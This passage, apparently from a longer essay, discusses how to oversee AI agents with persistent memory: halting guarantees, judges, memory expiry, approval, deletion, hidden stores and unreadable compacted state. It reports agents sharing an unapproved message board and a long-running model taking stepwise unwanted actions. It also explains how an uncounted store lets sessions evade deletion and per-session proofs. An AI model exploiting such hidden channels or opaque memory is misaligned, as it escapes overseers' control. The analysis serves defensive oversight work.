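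Busy beavers, the Turing machines of a given size that write the most symbols before they stop, illustrate the difficulty. No program can find them for every size, and in 2016 nobody had yet proved whether about 40 of the five-state machines ever stop. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024, which shows that people can sometimes prove particular cases of a problem that has no general solution.

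### Checking every state

Since a real computer has finite memory, its halting problem is decidable. A deterministic machine with M bits of memory and no new input must halt or repeat a state within 2^M steps, and if it repeats a state, it will loop forever. With three bits, running the machine for eight steps is enough to show whether it halts. If the machine takes input, a checker can try every possible next symbol from each state it reaches until it finds no new states.

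In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) conclude that this reply is useless in practice. They suggest about 2^80 states as a tractable limit, whereas a one-megabit memory has 2^1,000,000. Checking 2^80 states at 10^18 per second would take two weeks. A million-token window has 2^17,000,000 possible contents, a number with 5.1 million digits, and a computer a billion times faster would cut only nine digits from the time needed to check them all.

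They add that checking any computer takes a much larger one, which would itself need checking. In the simplest case, though, the obstacle is time rather than the checker's size. A checker can find out whether a machine that takes no input will loop forever by running two copies, one at double speed, and watching for a moment when both are in the same state. This takes little more than twice the machine's memory, but it may take on the order of 2^M steps.

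Shrinking a language model's memory doesn't make it practical to check every state, because a window of just five tokens has more than 2^80 possible contents. Exhaustive checking can still work for a small controller in the harness. A controller that stores 20 yes-or-no facts, such as which approvals a person has given, has about a million states. A checker could confirm that the controller never releases a payment without approval, whatever the model writes, but not that the approved payments are sensible.

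### Building the property in

Designers can prove a property without checking every state if they build the system so that the property must hold. Melo and colleagues recommend starting from components with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. For example, a network that estimates the chance that a picture shows a cat could output a number outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding a final step that forces the number into that range guarantees the property for every input and every setting of the weights.

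"Finite-State Limits on AI Systems with Growing Memory" extends the idea with a judge, a program that approves or rejects each output. When the judge rejects an output, the system returns a fixed reply that the judge is known to approve. Every output then satisfies the judge, however large the model's memory is. The hard part is writing a judge that captures what people want, and the fixed reply may be of little use.

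The judge can act only if the model finishes. A single pass always finishes, and a developer can cut off generation after a fixed number of tokens. But an agent runs the model in a loop, which may never end even though each pass does. Melo and colleagues therefore require that, within a fixed number of steps, the whole system reach a final state it cannot leave.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, a 2024 preprint by Melo and colleagues, proposes two ways to ensure that an AI system halts. One is a counter that ends the run. The other is a utility function U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R is the reward for reaching state s and C is a cost that grows with time t until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter is stronger because it works whatever the model computes. The time penalty works only if the model pursues U, and whether a model pursues its intended objective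 is the question that Melo and colleagues set out to make decidable. They concede that the penalty would reduce what the system can do over time.

Melo and colleagues also claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable, but halting alone is not enough if inputs can have any length. For example, a program could read a number n, run another program T for n steps, and misbehave only if T has stopped by then. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever misbehaves requires deciding whether T halts, which is the halting problem. The claim holds if one step limit applies to all inputs, because the system can then read only a limited amount before it stops, which leaves finitely many cases. There may still be far too many to check, and Melo and colleagues stress that a decidable system is not necessarily aligned.

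Persistent memory can undo the guarantee. If an agent's files survive when the counter stops it, the next session can continue from there, and the sessions together again form a loop with no fixed end. Either the counter would have to cover the whole life of the memory, or every session would have to start from the same state, so that a proof about one session applies to all of them.

A judge that sees one output at a time can also miss a series of steps that each look acceptable but could add up to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described this problem in its internal use of a model that can work for very long periods. The company paused access and then added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. On a small set of replayed cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more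 unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. This is the company's own assessment, but it suggests that an overseer needs a memory at least as long as the agent's run.

### Four ways to limit what a system keeps

Without a proof, an overseer can still limit how long a bad note affects the agent. The table compares four common methods.

| Method | What it removes | What it costs | What remains |
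| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh sessions | Everything in the agent's own memory | Repeated work and repeated instructions | Changes to files and outside services |
| Expiry | Notes that go unused for a set time | Facts the agent rarely needs | Notes in regular use |
| Approval of writes | Notes that a reviewer rejects | The reviewer's time | Approved notes that cause harm later |
| Deletion | Items that someone finds and selects | Whatever was useful in them | Copies, summaries and trained weights |

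ChatGPT's temporary chats do not create or update memories, but according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, they can still use existing memories unless the user chooses an unpersonalized chat.

Blockchain.News' *GitHub Copilot Gains Cross-Agent Memory System in Public Preview* reports that developers merged 90% of the code changes proposed by GitHub's coding agent when it had memories and 83% when it did not. GitHub was testing its own product, and a merged change is not always correct, but the loss from removing memory seems real but moderate. Starting each session without memory also has no effect during the session, and OpenAI expects long-running models to work for days or even weeks at a time.

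**Expiry.** GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) states that memories expire after 28 days. The product's documentation specifies that GitHub deletes memories that go unused for 28 days, and that the timer may restart whenever the agent successfully checks and uses one. A memory that the agent uses every four weeks could therefore last forever. This kind of expiry removes unused memories, but a wrong memory does most of its damage when the agent keeps using it. A fixed lifetime would remove those too, but the agent would have to relearn its most useful facts every month.

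**Approval of writes.** Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend that every new memory have a type, a limited scope and a record of its source, and that it pass a policy check before the system stores it. If 20 agents each save 50 notes a day and a human reviewer spends a minute on each note, review takes almost 17 hours a day. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that reviewers without enough time or authority provide only nominal oversight, and suggest planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find.

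A careful reviewer could have approved both severance emails in the previous section, because the error arose when the software merged them. Reviewers would therefore have to approve summaries as well as original notes.

GitHub instead has its agents check a memory against the code it cites when they are about to use it. GitHub (2026) planted false memories that cited irrelevant or nonexistent code, and reports that the agents found the contradictions and corrected the memories in every test case. This method suits facts about code, but a note about what a user prefers or what a manager once promised may have nothing to check it against.

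**Deletion.** Removing a fact from ChatGPT can take several steps. Deleting a chat may not delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat. The fact may also be in the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files or a connected app such as Gmail. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT mention the fact less often but does not delete its source. Ding and colleagues similarly describe forgetting as changing what is retrieved rather than erasing it.

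Information is harder to remove from a model's weights. OpenAI may use personal chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user leaves the setting that allows this on. Deleting a chat afterwards does not retrain a model already trained on it. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* also exempts chats from deletion if the company has already separated them from the user's account and identity.

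Deletion also does not undo what the agent has done elsewhere, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Rollback means reversing a stored item together with its consequences. Ding and colleagues call it the rarest capability in this field.

### Which memories to limit

Kasneci and Kasneci combine these methods into a default of "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence". Their paper is a perspective piece with no experiments of its own, so it does not show how much safety the default would add. Revocability is probably the hardest part to achieve, because a deleted fact can survive in many places.

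Companies have instead moved toward more memory. In April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory from a list of saved items to all of a user's past conversations. In March 2026, GitHub turned its memory feature on by default for individual subscribers, who previously had to turn it on themselves. The merge rates help explain why, since a company that adopted a strict default when its competitors did not would have a less useful product.

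Less memory isn't always safer either. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. None of the measures OpenAI lists restricts what the model remembers. This and the rules lost in compaction both suggest that an overseer should limit what the agent collects along the way and protect the instructions it started with.

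How complete a deletion must be also depends on whether the aim is privacy or control. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. These logs leave the deletion incomplete for a user who wants a fact gone, but they don't weaken control of the agent if it can never read them, and they may help explain a later failure. An overseer can therefore keep a full record while giving the agent a short one, but must then protect the full record as well.

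### Stores that nobody counted

All of these limits hold only if the overseer knows every place where the agent can store things and counts them all. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated test agents were sharing a message board that nobody had approved.

A single overlooked memory store can defeat several limits at once. Suppose an operator wipes an agent's memory after every session, but each session can leave a 2,000-token message where later sessions can read it. Each message carries up to 34,000 bits, so after 1,000 sessions the messages can hold 34 million bits, twice the capacity of a million-token window. The sessions are no longer independent, so a proof about one doesn't cover the rest. Expiry and deletion also fail, because they apply only to the official memory.

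The overseer can find such a store by tracing whether each output can come back as input, as in the earlier count, but only if the tracing covers all the agents together, since one agent may write what another reads.

Testers can also check for missed stores by giving one session a random string that could not occur by chance, ending the session, and searching for the string in what later sessions read and write. If the string appears, something carried it over. If it doesn't, a missed store may still exist, because the agent may have had no reason to save the string or may have saved a paraphrase.

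It is safer to block every path by default and open only the ones the overseer has counted. The count is then complete as long as the block works. But an agent with no access to the web, shared tools or other agents can do much less, and each path the operator reopens adds to the count.

### Text that people can read

The format of a memory store determines how well an overseer can inspect and edit it. A person can search a text file, correct a line and compare today's version with last week's. None of this works on a vector of activations, where a single fact may be spread over thousands of numbers. An overseer therefore needs readable memory to approve writes or to delete one fact without discarding the rest. Readable memory also keeps opaque serial depth from growing with each session.

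Some current products store part of their state in a form that customers cannot read. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes an encrypted item that carries earlier state and reasoning into the next request in fewer tokens and is "not intended to be human-interpretable". xAI's *Advanced API Usage* also shows compacted conversations as an opaque block that the customer must pass back unchanged.

The encrypted item could contain ordinary text or vectors, and the encryption doesn't show which. Encryption can also serve privacy, since OpenAI presents the feature as suitable for customers whose data it does not retain. If the item is text, OpenAI may be able to read it even though the customer cannot, and the limit on unwritten reasoning still holds. If it contains vectors, nobody can read it directly. An outside overseer would need to know what the item contains and have a way to inspect it.

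Text takes up more room than vectors. A vector of 5,376 sixteen-bit numbers, as in the earlier Gemma example, can hold at most 86,016 bits, or about 5,060 tokens at 17 bits each. Trained networks use far less of this capacity. At the 0.39 bits per number that Chen and colleagues estimated for their small networks, the vector would hold about 120 tokens. It would still replace that many tokens that the model would otherwise have to read, saving time and space in the context window.

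OpenAI recommends compaction to balance quality, cost and latency. Much of that benefit comes from shortening the context, which a readable summary also does. In Lencevicius's small experiment, text summaries and notes closed most of the gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses. The disadvantage of readable memory may be larger on other tasks, but this result gives some reason to think it can be nearly as useful as compaction.

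A reasonable rule would be that anything an agent keeps between sessions must be text, and that the overseer must be able to read exactly what the agent reads. Caches could be exempt if the software can rebuild them from the text. A summary of the memory would not be enough, because it could leave out something the agent reads. ChatGPT shows users such a summary, but OpenAI notes that it may omit details, and that the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that shaped the reply.

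Someone also has to read the text. A 1 MB notes file holds about 170,000 words, which would take a person more than 11 hours to read at 250 words per minute. A 20 KB file takes about 14 minutes, so a person can read it before each day's work.
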